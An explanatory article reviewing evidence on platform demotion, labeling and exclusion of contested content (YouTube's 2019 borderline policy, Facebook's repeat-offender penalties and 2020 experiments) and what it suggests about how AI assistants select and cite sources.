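# What evidence on search and recommendation demotion teaches about AI assistants filtering sources

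## Demotion, labels, demonetization and exclusion, and how an AI assistant picks sources

Content demotion means ranking a post, video or website lower, or recommending it less often, while leaving it available to anyone who looks for it. Since about 2017, large online platforms have demoted contested content, which is legal material that people dispute as false, unreliable, extreme or heavily partisan. They have also put notices on it, cut off its advertising income, or kept it out of recommendations entirely. AI assistants (chatbots and AI search features that write an answer, often from web pages) now make a similar choice whenever they pick pages to read and cite. Researchers have studied the platforms for nearly a decade and assistants for much less time, so the question is which of the older findings also apply to assistants.

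### Four measures short of deletion

In one example of demotion, Facebook ranked posts with exaggerated or sensational health claims so low in its feed that far fewer users saw them, according to *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (2025). Facebook's owner, Meta, withdrew its rule on sensationalist health content in July 2025, along with thirteen others, according to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. A label is a notice about the reliability, ownership or accuracy of a source or item, such as a fact-checker's verdict under a post. Demonetization withdraws advertising or other platform revenue. A demonetized YouTube video stays up, but its maker earns little or nothing from ads.

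Exclusion leaves a source out of results, recommendations or answers altogether, though the source stays on the web. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) gives a clear example from Tumblr, which once let users post explicit images and tag them as porn but returned no results when someone searched for that tag.

Platforms also combine these measures. When Reddit quarantines a forum, visitors see a warning screen and must choose to continue, as *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) describes. Reddit also removes the forum's posts from the front page and from search for anyone who has not subscribed. Because a quarantine is both a label and an exclusion, a study of quarantines cannot easily separate the effects of the two.

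The literature's terms are inconsistent. Gillespie uses "reduction" for both demotion and exclusion from recommendations, and many users call both "shadowbanning". The European Union's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, counts demotion and demonetization as content moderation alongside removal. Distinguishing demotion from exclusion is useful here because only a demoted item can still surface for a user whose interests match it closely.

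### False, unreliable, borderline and partisan

A false claim is false no matter who publishes it, while a source's reliability depends on its record. An unreliable site may well publish a true article, and a good newspaper may publish a false one.

"Borderline" describes how close an item comes to breaking a platform's own rules. YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and less harmful misinformation, including videos promoting phony miracle cures. But much borderline content makes no factual claim. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* lists sexually suggestive photos, profanity and gore among its examples.

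A strongly partisan outlet can still get its facts right, so *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) scores leaning and quality separately. The leaning score, which does not measure accuracy, runs from −1 to +1 and depends on who shares an outlet's links. It draws on data that match more than 1.5 million Twitter users to their voter registration records.

These categories also change over time. Facebook stopped using "broadly untrusted" publishers as a ranking signal in March 2023, and in October 2023 it replaced its general rule on borderline content with ranking tailored to each user. Two studies of "borderline content on Facebook" a few years apart may therefore measure different things, so each result needs to be reported with the definition that study used.

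### How a ranking penalty works

A recommendation system usually gathers a few hundred items that might suit the user, then scores and sorts them. The score mostly predicts engagement. Twitter published its formula in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that the system estimates the probability of each action (a like, a reply, a retweet), multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results.

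score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

A ranking penalty multiplies that score by a factor below one, and the system sorts the list again. Suppose five posts score 0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50, and the platform applies a factor of 0.6 to the top one. Its score falls to 0.54 and it drops from first place to fourth. If the next-best post in another user's feed scores only 0.50, the penalized post would still rank first there with its score of 0.54.

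*MultiSlot ReRanker* (2024) reports tests on LinkedIn's feed with factors of about this size, from 0.6 to 0.9, though their purpose was to stop one creator from filling the feed, not to demote contested content. Platforms disclose little about the penalties they apply to contested material, but Meta states that the strength can vary with the poster's past violations and with the system's confidence in its prediction. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers, suggests another method, which is to move an item down by a fixed number of places, such as 100.

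How many views a post loses when it is ranked lower depends on how far people scroll. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) models one user who sees 5 posts on average and another who sees 20, setting a parameter λ to 0.8 for the first and 0.95 for the second. Those averages fit a reader who continues from each post to the next with probability λ. Such a reader reaches the fourth post with probability λ³, which is about 51% for the first user and 86% for the second. A post moved from first to fourth place would therefore lose about half its views from the first user and a seventh from the second.

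Sharing also affects how much reach a demoted post loses. In a simulation for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lowered the chance that a user would see a post in their feed. A 10% reduction hardly changed how far the post traveled, while a 20% reduction shrank its reach tenfold, because too few people saw it to keep passing it on. Narayanan cautions that the specific numbers are unimportant, but the response is not proportional, so a penalty factor of 0.6 is no evidence that a post lost 40% of its audience. The same holds for boosts. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, but their reach could have risen by less than twofold or more than fourfold.

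### Counting exposure

Exposure means how often people see a source or item. The sum to keep in mind has four terms:

total exposure = recommendations + search + subscriptions + outside links

A hypothetical video gets 100 views, of which 40 come from recommendations, 25 from search, 20 from subscribers and 15 from links on other sites. A 70% cut in recommendation views removes 28 views and leaves 72. If views from the other sources don't change, the fractional fall in total views is the cut multiplied by the original share from recommendations (0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28). YouTube's 2019 policy was similarly limited, since affected videos could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's own subscribers.

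The other terms may also change. If 10 of those lost viewers search for the video instead, the fall shrinks to 18. This is displacement, the movement of audiences or publishers to another route or site after a restriction. The fall could instead grow to 33 if the smaller audience posts fewer links and 5 outside views disappear as well. Gillespie points out that an item's circulation tomorrow depends partly on who sees it today, so there is no "normal" reach to compare against.

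The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* explains that on some platforms, the main feed can mix posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers. A demotion that applies across the whole feed, like Facebook's, reduces a post's reach through both subscriptions and recommendations.

Views, clicks, shares and citations are not interchangeable measures of exposure. Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026), in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, simulated four kinds of platform and switched each from newest-first to most-popular-first ordering. On the TikTok-like platform, a message appeared in the feeds of 99% fewer simulated users on average, but six times as many looked at it. A researcher who counted only feed appearances would have wrongly concluded that fewer users saw the message. On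 the Reddit-like platform, neither number changed.

### The steps of an assistant's answer

An AI assistant produces an answer in several stages, and a source can drop out at any of them. AI search systems typically combine a language model with a web search engine, so whatever the engine demotes reaches the model late or not at all. The developer documentation of two large providers, OpenAI's *Web search* and Anthropic's *Web search tool*, describes most of these stages.

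| Step | How a source drops out | Who decides | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing queries | The model answers from memory, or words the query so that the source does not match | The model, steered by the developer's instructions | The queries, if the app displays them |
| Retrieval (searching for and collecting pages) | The engine ranks the page too low, or a domain list shuts it out | The search engine, the developer or a customer's administrator | Normally nothing |
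| Choosing pages to read | The model opens other results, or its code discards this one | The model | Little, unless the app lists the pages consulted |
| Writing | The model reads the page and uses none of it | The model | Only a mismatch between the pages consulted and the answer |
| Citing | The answer draws on the page without naming it | The model | The citations that remain |

Domain lists at the retrieval step are the bluntest tool. OpenAI lets a developer name up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains. Anthropic accepts either kind of list in a request, but not both, and an organization's administrator can also restrict domains. A list of allowed domains is a strict allowlist, which permits nothing else. A soft allowlist only states a preference, such as a line in the developer's instructions asking the model to favor certain publishers, and the model may not follow it. Even strict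 settings can fail. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports that blocked domains still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests (about 6%).

Later steps are harder to follow. Recent Claude models can write and run code that filters search results before the model reads them, to remove irrelevant text. Developers can also choose to omit the raw results of these searches from the response. OpenAI gives developers the full list of web addresses the model consulted, which it notes is often longer than the list of citations. Ordinary users see the citations and whatever else the app's designer chose to show.

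Two differences between an AI assistant and a social feed seem important. First, a patient user can still scroll down to a demoted post, but an answer that cites only five sources leaves out the sixth, so a modest fall in the search ranking can exclude a source entirely. Second, Narayanan observes that a search engine has less freedom than a recommender because it is constrained by the user's search term, but with an assistant, the model writes that term.

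### What source rating lists are

Most studies identify unreliable sources using a source rating list, which scores websites for reliability or political leaning. Studies often use NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Yang's study of AI search takes its quality scores from an earlier academic project that combined several lists to give each of 11,520 websites a single score between 0 and 1. Websites scoring below 0.5 count as low quality.

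Each score applies to a whole site, so a careful article on a poor site counts as unreliable. Coverage is also partial. In Yang's data, 71.5% of the cited news outlets had a quality rating. Those outlets drew about 81% of the news citations, but news made up only 9% of all citations, so the quality findings rest on roughly 7% of what the assistants cited. We can infer almost nothing about the other 93% from a low share of "unreliable" news citations. The lists are also politically disputed (see "Political bias, notice and appeal").

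### What each type of study can show

Unlike deletion, demotion leaves little trace, because the post stays up but reaches fewer people. Leerssen's *An end to shadow banning?* describes such sanctions as undetectable to those they affect. The strength of evidence about demotion therefore depends largely on how the researcher got it.

A before-and-after comparison tracks views or shares around the date of a policy change. It can cover a whole platform over months, but the result also includes the effects of anything else that happened at the same time, such as an election, a wave of deletions, or a second change to the ranking. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) used YouTube's changes to study sharing on other sites, and had the further problem that outsiders could not tell which borderline videos had passed YouTube's classifier. A comparison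 group helps. A cutoff also helps, because items just above and just below it are otherwise much alike.

Automated audits run scripted accounts on a platform, or put scripted questions to an assistant, and record the results. They are good evidence of what a system offers under controlled conditions. Because they involve no real people, they cannot show what anyone watches or believes. Yang also warns that simulated queries may not resemble real ones.

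User panels record what real people see and click, usually with their consent and through software on their devices. Panels are the best source of data on what people are exposed to, including how much comes through subscriptions or outside links. But people choose much of what they see, and a panel alone cannot fully separate their choices from the platform's.

Only a randomized experiment, which assigns the measure to some users by chance, can directly estimate the measure's effect. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two such trials with 200,000 users of the neighborhood network Nextdoor, and its title states the result. Outside researchers can run smaller experiments with browser extensions that reorder a volunteer's feed, but these cannot show whether a platform-wide policy would change what everyone else shares or what publishers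 decide to make. Results also may not transfer between platforms because, as Saeed and colleagues note, each real platform has its own structure and its own algorithm, and no existing testbed lets researchers vary the two separately.

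## YouTube's 2019 cut in recommendations of borderline videos

On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would cut recommendations of borderline videos and harmful misinformation. Its examples were videos promoting phony miracle cures, claiming that the earth is flat, or giving false accounts of the 9/11 attacks. YouTube expected the change to affect less than 1% of the videos on the site and began with a very small set of videos in the United States. The change did not apply to search results or subscribers' recommendations, so only people who had not sought out these videos would see fewer of them.

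To decide which videos are borderline, YouTube has human evaluators rate a sample and trains a model to imitate their ratings across the site. Each evaluated video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors judge some medical claims, according to YouTube's December 2019 post *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*. By January 2022, YouTube had a page telling users that evaluators considered whether a video was inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant, or capable of causing harm. On the same page, YouTube stated that it did not proactively recommend any borderline video to people who had not subscribed to the channel that posted it. That amounts to excluding these videos from nonsubscribers' recommendations, a stricter rule than the 2019 policy of "reducing" such recommendations.

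### YouTube's own figures

YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (June 2019) reported that views of borderline videos from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States. In December, the company reported that watch time from recommendations to people who did not subscribe to the channel had fallen by 70% on average between January and a four-week period in September and October.

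The 50% figure is a fall in views and the 70% figure is a fall in watch time, though researchers often cite both as watch time. The 70% figure also covers only non-subscribers, so the two figures don't show that the cut deepened from 50% to 70%. Neither post gives the number of views or hours behind its percentage. YouTube also didn't disclose what share of the viewing came from recommendations before the cut, so outsiders cannot work out the fall in total exposure.

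YouTube has published one figure for total views, but it concerns an earlier and harsher measure. In 2017 the company limited recommendations of supremacist videos and restricted features such as comments and sharing. Views of those videos fell by 80% on average, and there is no way to tell how much of the drop came from limiting recommendations.

### Fewer conspiracy videos in "watch next"

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, independently checked the company's claim. They assembled a list of news and information channels, about 1,080 of which remained at the end of the study. Every day their program collected the first 20 videos that YouTube suggested watching after each channel's latest video. They kept the 1,000 most recommended videos of each day and analyzed more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months.

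A classifier then estimated how likely each video was to promote a conspiracy theory. The researchers had trained it on about 1,100 videos that they sorted by hand, looking for ones that explained events as secret plots, contradicted scientific consensus, offered supposed inside knowledge in place of evidence, and made claims nobody could disprove. It used the title, description, tags, transcript and comments, and the wording of the comments carried about half the weight. In a test on 340 other videos, 78% of those it flagged were conspiratorial in a human's judgment (its precision), and it caught 86% of the conspiratorial ones (its recall). The researchers corrected for false alarms but not for misses, so their estimates of how often YouTube recommended conspiratorial videos are probably a little low. The trend should be more reliable, provided the error rates held steady.

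Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of recommendations at their peak, around the end of 2018. The share fell steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached 3% in early June, about 70% below the peak, before rising again. Faddoul and colleagues also weighted each recommendation by the views of the video it appeared next to, which measures exposure better because a suggestion beside a popular video reaches more people. The weighted share peaked at about 6%, reached its low in May 2019 and then rose steadily. By early 2020 it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

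Even the 40% fall may overstate the policy's effect. Faddoul and colleagues describe a "conspiracy boom" just before the announcement, and a measurement that starts near a peak will tend to show a fall whatever the platform does. But a general loss of interest would not easily explain why the fall was so uneven across channels. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the recommended conspiracy videos before April 2019 supplied less than 0.5% afterward. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from under 0.5% to 25%. Faddoul and colleagues concluded that YouTube was selecting mostly by channel. Large channels that mixed ordinary videos with conspiratorial ones seemed to escape the cut.

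They offer three possible reasons for the rebound: creators had learned to evade the system, YouTube had replaced manual decisions with automated ones, or it had relaxed its criteria. They could not tell from their data which of these explained it. The audit did show that YouTube could be thorough when it chose to be. It found few recommended videos on the flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, the three subjects YouTube had named, and none promoting conspiracy theories about the coronavirus, although many such videos were on the site.

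The audit's main limit is that it used no logged-in accounts. Every request came from a US address without a cookie, so YouTube had no viewing history with which to personalize recommendations, as it does for real users. In a sample of 361 real users, Bisbee, Brown and colleagues found that recommendations differed with how skeptical a person was about the 2020 election (*Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*). Someone who watched conspiracy videos every day in 2019 may have seen a much smaller reduction than the audit measured, or none.

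A second audit found a steeper fall in a different category. Suzor's 2019 report for a research program at Queensland University of Technology tracked the "Alternative Influence Network", a list of political channels compiled by the researcher Rebecca Lewis. The list ranges from white nationalists to people who call themselves conservatives or libertarians, as Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022) explains. Suzor found that these channels made up 7.8% of recommendations in the first two weeks of February 2019 and 0.4% in the two weeks after February 15, as Cody Buntain and colleagues report in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*.

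Changing tastes are unlikely to explain a 95% fall within a month. But YouTube had made hundreds of changes to its recommendations in the previous year, so the timing alone doesn't show that the borderline policy caused the fall. If it did, the policy affected political commentary as well as the miracle cures and flat-earth videos mentioned in the announcement.

### Sharing on Twitter and Reddit

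A demoted video can still spread through links on other sites. Buntain and colleagues therefore counted links to YouTube in about 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts, from four months before the announcement to four months after. They had no list of the demoted videos, so they used the conspiracy videos that Faddoul's team had flagged and videos from the Alternative Influence Network as stand-ins. They added all the videos from 80 channels that had each produced at least 15 flagged ones, and used mainstream news as a comparison group.

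Their method, an interrupted time series, fits a model to the daily counts and asks whether the pattern changed at a known date:

ln(Vₜ + 1) = β₁ ln(Yₜ + 1) + β₂ ln(Vₜ₋₁ + 1) + β₃T + β₄d

Vₜ is the number of links to one group of videos on day t, and Yₜ is the number of links to any YouTube video. T switches from 0 to 1 at the announcement, so β₃ measures any sudden jump. The last term, d, counts the days since the announcement, so β₄ measures any gradual change, which is where the effect of a phased rollout should appear.

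| Group of videos | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conspiracy videos | Down about 0.7% a day | Down about 0.7% a day |
| Alternative Influence Network | Down about 0.3% a day | Down about 0.3% a day |
| All videos from conspiracy-oriented channels | No significant change | Jump of about 16%, no trend |
| Mainstream news | Upward trend | Jump of about 10% and upward trend |

A decline of 0.7% a day would add up to almost 60% if it held for the full four months. But on average, flagged videos' share of YouTube links was only 21% lower on Twitter and 41% lower on Reddit after the announcement.

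It is unclear how much of the decline in sharing YouTube caused. The equation doesn't account for a trend already under way before January 2019, and Buntain and colleagues cite work suggesting that interest in far-right YouTube videos had peaked in 2017. Sharing of the flagged conspiracy videos dropped in April, when Faddoul's team saw recommendations fall. But sharing of the Alternative Influence Network dropped only in mid-May, three months after the sharp fall in recommendations that Suzor found. The evidence for an effect beyond YouTube is therefore stronger for conspiracy videos than for the political channels. In both cases the study measured links to videos, which can fall even if viewership doesn't.

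The rise in sharing from conspiracy-oriented channels is the most worrying result, but also among the least certain. Sharing of mainstream news also jumped on Reddit, so part of the rise may reflect growing interest in news and politics generally. The simple averages also show the opposite pattern from the model, with conspiracy-oriented channels' share of YouTube links up 29% on Twitter and only 5% on Reddit. If the rise is real, Buntain and colleagues see two likely explanations. The channels may have deleted or toned down their riskiest videos, or YouTube may have filled the empty recommendation slots with milder videos from the same channels, which would be displacement within YouTube.

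### Who still watched in 2020

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to log the YouTube videos that 1,181 Americans opened between July and December 2020, and the recommendations beside them. The researchers used expert lists, not YouTube's categories, to define "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as marginalized ones, and "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists. Joe Rogan's channel accounted for 21.8% of the time spent on alternative channels.

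Only 15% of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and 6% watched anything from an extremist one. Eighty percent of the time spent on alternative channels came from 1.7% of participants, and 80% of the time spent on extremist channels came from 0.6%. People who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 92.9% of views of alternative channels and 84.7% of views of extremist channels.

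Links from outside YouTube preceded about half the views of both types. They also preceded 41.7% of mainstream news views, so they are not unique to extreme content. These links limit what a change to recommendations can achieve. In *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix Its Extremism Problem*, Ballard (2023) gives this as one reason not to treat the matter as settled.

Chen and colleagues also looked for "rabbit holes", cases where a recommendation took someone to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching, and they subscribed to no channels of that type. This happened to 3% of participants and made up 0.01% of video visits. The researchers treat this as a lower bound. Even a tiny rate can involve many people on a site with billions of users.

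Low exposure among non-subscribers could mean that the demotion worked or that non-subscribers had never watched much of this material. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a panel from before 2019 that recorded the same data, and none exists. Chen and colleagues compare their results with a browsing panel covering 2016 to 2019, but it lacked data on recommendations and subscriptions. Viewing was already concentrated in a small group then, so the concentration in 2020 is weak evidence that the policy worked.

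The subscribers also complicate the inference. YouTube exempted them from the change, so their share of the remaining views would rise even if their habits stayed the same. Some may also have discovered the channels through recommendations before 2019, a possibility that Chen and colleagues acknowledge their data cannot rule out.

### Separating the recommender from the viewer's taste

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined a panel, which records what people chose from the options they had, with an audit, which ordinarily records only the options. The researchers took real people's viewing histories and had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube would treat all four alike. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the person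 had watched. The other three chose videos by rule, with one taking the top sidebar suggestion, another a random sidebar suggestion, and the third a random homepage suggestion.

The difference between the two kinds of account isolates the person's own choices:

preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following account's videos

Suppose a person's next 60 videos average 0.15 on a scale where higher means further right, and the account that follows recommendations averages 0.05. The preference is the difference, 0.10, which means the recommender would have led that person to more moderate videos than the ones they picked. A negative number would mean it pushed them further right.

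The 125 histories were deliberately weighted toward heavy viewers of far-right channels. The preference was positive on average under all three rules. It was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right video in a person's history. A separate run with far-left histories gave similar results. When accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90 videos.

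Using an earlier type of audit, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* found that automated accounts trained on very right-wing videos got slightly more extreme suggestions as they went along. The average slant moved from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. This is compatible with the result above, because recommendations can drift a little to the right and still be milder than what a committed viewer would choose unaided.

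The bots do not measure the effect of the 2019 change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran them in early 2023 and restrict their conclusion to the period after the change, because nobody can now test the old version of YouTube. A recommender that steered everyone toward moderate videos, with no penalty on borderline ones, could produce the same gap. The method also takes each person's taste as given, although years of earlier recommendations may have helped form it.

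### The policy in 2025 and 2026

YouTube extended the change to every market where it operates in March 2021, and its policy page still described it in June 2025. On that page, YouTube said it aimed to keep "views of non-subscribed, recommended borderline content below 0.5%", without specifying 0.5% of what. If it meant 0.5% of all views, the goal would be easy to meet, because borderline videos make up only a fraction of 1% of viewing on the site. Keeping the figure below 0.5% of borderline videos' own views would require YouTube to exclude them from recommendations almost entirely. Tubefilter (2022) reported a similar figure in the second sense from YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, who said recommendations supplied "significantly below 1%" of views of borderline content.

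In March 2026 YouTube's help pages still had a section on reducing the spread of borderline content, and in June YouTube was telling creators that "not all videos are eligible to be recommended". In October 2026 it announced a different use of the same tool, saying it would stop recommending unoriginal Shorts, its short vertical videos (Romero, 2026, *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content*).

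The British government has proposed making trusted broadcasters such as the BBC easier to find on YouTube during major news events. YouTube objected that this could reduce other creators' reach (Sood, 2026, *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm*). The objection has some merit, since a recommendation slot given to one channel is unavailable to others, but it applies equally to YouTube's own practice of favoring authoritative news.

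Outsiders still have few ways to check how YouTube applies the policy to a particular video. For Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation*, published in October 2026, two fact-checking organizations reported more than 300 climate misinformation videos in French and Spanish to the two platforms. YouTube never answered. It may have ignored the reports or quietly stopped recommending some of the videos.

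## Facebook's demotion of untrustworthy sources

Facebook openly penalized whole sources for their records, while YouTube's 2019 policy judged videos one at a time, even if the reduction in recommendations seemed to depend mostly on the channel. Outside fact-checking organizations rated posts and links on Facebook, and a false rating counted as a strike against the page, group, account or website responsible. Two strikes within 90 days made a source a "repeat offender", and Facebook could then rank everything from it lower, including accurate posts. The fact-checkers published only about 300 checks in the United States in January 2020, but Facebook's software matched their verdicts to far more content and labeled about 180 million items that year, according to Rizoiu (2026), in the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*.

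Facebook is also the platform where researchers have tested most directly whether seeing less from such sources changes what people believe.

### The repeat-offender penalty

In *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*, Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022) inferred which sources were probably being penalized, because Facebook disclosed little about how it applied the penalty. They used two databases of links that fact-checkers had rated false, and counted a website or group as a repeat offender for as long as it had at least two such links in the previous 90 days. They compared its engagement (likes and other reactions, shares and comments) in those periods with its engagement the rest of the time.

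The researchers also used a second method for groups. Some administrators had complained publicly by posting Facebook's notice that it had reduced their group's distribution. For these groups, they compared the 30 days before each notice with the 30 days after it.

| Sources | How the researchers identified them | Median change in engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 275 websites | Widely shared links that Facebook's fact-checking partners rated false | Down 41% per article |
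| 168 other websites, mostly smaller | Links that the fact-checker Science Feedback rated false | Down 47% per article |
| 138 groups | Links that Science Feedback rated false | Down 31% per post |
| About 80 groups | The administrator posted Facebook's notice | Down 16% per post |

These periods may differ in other ways, since a site that has just published two false stories may be covering unusual news. The best evidence that the penalty caused the drop comes from its timing. An earlier study by two of the same researchers found that engagement with Facebook pages fell by about half after a second strike, but engagement with groups did not fall in 2019 and 2020. Facebook began penalizing groups on a large scale in February 2021, and engagement with groups fell after a second strike that year. Vincent and colleagues think their figures are too low, if anything, because their databases lacked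 some of Facebook's fact-checks, so they would have counted some penalized periods as normal.

The researchers used engagement because Facebook did not give them view counts, but engagement is only a rough guide to views. Suppose a post gets 400 views from loyal followers, 5% of whom react to it, and 600 views from other people, 1% of whom react. That makes 26 reactions. A penalty that removes those 600 views cuts total views by 60% but reactions by only 23%. Reactions could instead fall by more than views if the penalty hides posts mainly from the people who react most. Engagement also leaves out anyone who reads a false headline and believes it without clicking anything.

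Total engagement did not fall in the long run. Engagement with the groups showed no trend during 2021. Engagement with the websites rose until mid-2020 and then declined, but sharing of the same sites on Twitter followed the same pattern. Twitter had no partnership with fact-checkers, so Facebook's penalty probably didn't cause the decline.

This finding does not show that the penalty failed, because total engagement might have risen without it. The penalty could also hold total engagement down without producing a downward trend if sources enter and leave it at a steady rate. The finding does rule out a steady decline in these sources' audiences as strikes accumulated.

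The penalty also had little visible effect on what the groups posted. In the 81 groups that publicized their notice, the median number of posts a day fell from 14.4 to 11.9, but the drop was not statistically significant. The median share of links to sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates low or very low for factual accuracy was 10% both before and after.

Administrators could cancel strikes more easily than they could change their habits. Deleting the offending post canceled a group's strike, and the owner of a page or website could cancel one by adding a correction. Deletions and corrections are good in themselves, but they may come after most of the audience has seen the post, and they leave the source with a clean record. Vincent and colleagues suggest that Facebook should count a canceled strike as half a strike and look back further than 90 days.

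### The emergency changes of 2020

Around the November 2020 US presidential election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed to curb misinformation about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of these changes from a Meta dataset on views of widely shared links. They counted an outlet as untrustworthy if Media Bias/Fact Check rated its factual reporting mixed, low or very low, which is much broader than a two-strike definition.

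The share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% in the period from election day 2020 to early March 2021. Classifying outlets by NewsGuard's ratings gave similar results. Articles from untrustworthy outlets also got fewer views on average, so a surge of interest in mainstream news cannot fully explain the drop. However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and Meta has not disclosed when it made most of the changes or what effect they had. A wave of false election stories may also have offset part of the changes' effect, in which case the true effect was larger than 24%.

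The changes overlapped with a well-known experiment reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), in which Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook users a newest-first feed from September 24 to December 23, 2020. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the standard ranked feed than in the newest-first feed, yet the two groups' political attitudes did not measurably differ. Meta had altered the ranked feed partway through the experiment, and the paper did not mention this. Bagchi and colleagues therefore object that the ranked feed was not standard at the time.

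Election day fell on the 41st day of the 91-day experiment. If the emergency changes lowered the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed by 24% from then on and did not affect the newest-first feed, they lowered the ranked feed's share by an average of about 13% over the whole experiment. On these assumptions, the ranked feed's share without the changes would still have been about 32% below the newest-first feed's, instead of 41%. This is only a rough illustration, because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently.

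This criticism applies less to the finding on attitudes, because the emergency changes widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two groups. That should have made any effect of the content easier to detect. However, the changes make it harder to say how a newest-first feed compares with Facebook's usual feed.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The editors of *Science*, which published it, thought readers needed more than that and wrote an editorial saying that Meta's emergency efforts may have swayed the conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique of such collaborations with Meta, extends the complaint to the project's other original papers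 and argues that the omission raises fundamental questions about their data.

Meta dropped the emergency measures. Bagchi and colleagues cite internal documents and interviews in which some employees said the company did so for the sake of growth.

### The 2026 experiment

Guess and colleagues changed the order of the whole feed, which altered many things besides the amount of misinformation. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, *Science Advances*, July 2026) reports a second experiment, from the same collaboration between Meta and outside academics, that isolated untrustworthy sources.

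The researchers first measured how much content from untrustworthy sources people saw, using data on all active adult US accounts. A source counted as untrustworthy if it had two or more strikes from Meta. The table combines figures from Rizoiu's article and from AdNews' *STUDY* (2026).

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts measured | 231 million | 200 million |
| Untrustworthy share of what the median user saw | 1.1% | 0.1% |
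| Accounts that received about 80% of the exposure | 53 million (23%) | 22 million (11%) |
| Untrustworthy share for the most exposed 2.5% of users | 14% or more | 10% or more |
| Untrustworthy posts viewed per day, without and with the intervention | 5.6 and 2.6 | 22.9 and 10.6 |

How large users' exposure to untrustworthy sources looks depends on which content is counted. For the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, nearly 6 million accounts, these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. Most feed content is not about politics, so untrustworthy sources made up a far smaller share of everything those users saw.

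Most of the exposure came from sources that users had chosen to follow, and less came from recommendations and reshared posts. Similarly, subscribers made up most of the audience for extremist channels on YouTube in 2020. But YouTube exempted recommendations to subscribers from its cut, whereas Facebook also demoted posts from followed sources, so its intervention could reach the people who saw most of the material.

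The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, the same dates as the newest-first experiment. Nearly 16,000 users agreed to take part, and Meta removed posts by untrustworthy sources from half of these users' feeds. The posts stayed on the platform, but removing them from feeds was a stronger measure than the ranking penalty that Vincent and colleagues studied.

Exposure in the feed fell by about 70%, but the daily views in the table fell by only about 54%. The most likely reason is that the table also includes views outside the feed, for example when people visited a page directly. If those views did not change, the feed accounted for about three-quarters of exposure to these sources before the drop (0.54 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.77).

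The researchers had registered ten outcomes for each platform in advance, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, political polarization, trust in the media and attitudes toward the election. They found no statistically significant effect on any of them, even among the participants who had seen the most untrustworthy content beforehand.

### How much the null result rules out

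A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect large enough to matter. Sample size is a rough guide to this. With 8,000 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval normally extends about 0.03 standard deviations either side of the estimate, or about 0.04 if each platform had half the participants. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, both margins are less than one point. An experiment of this size can therefore rule out all but a very small average effect.

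It is much less informative about the heaviest users. If the most exposed group made up 2.5% of the sample, it would include about 400 people, and the interval for them alone would extend about four points either side of the estimate. If the removal shifted their beliefs by three points and nobody else's, the full-sample average would move by less than a tenth of a point, and both tests would probably miss the change. Rizoiu also notes that the estimates for heavy consumers are less precise.

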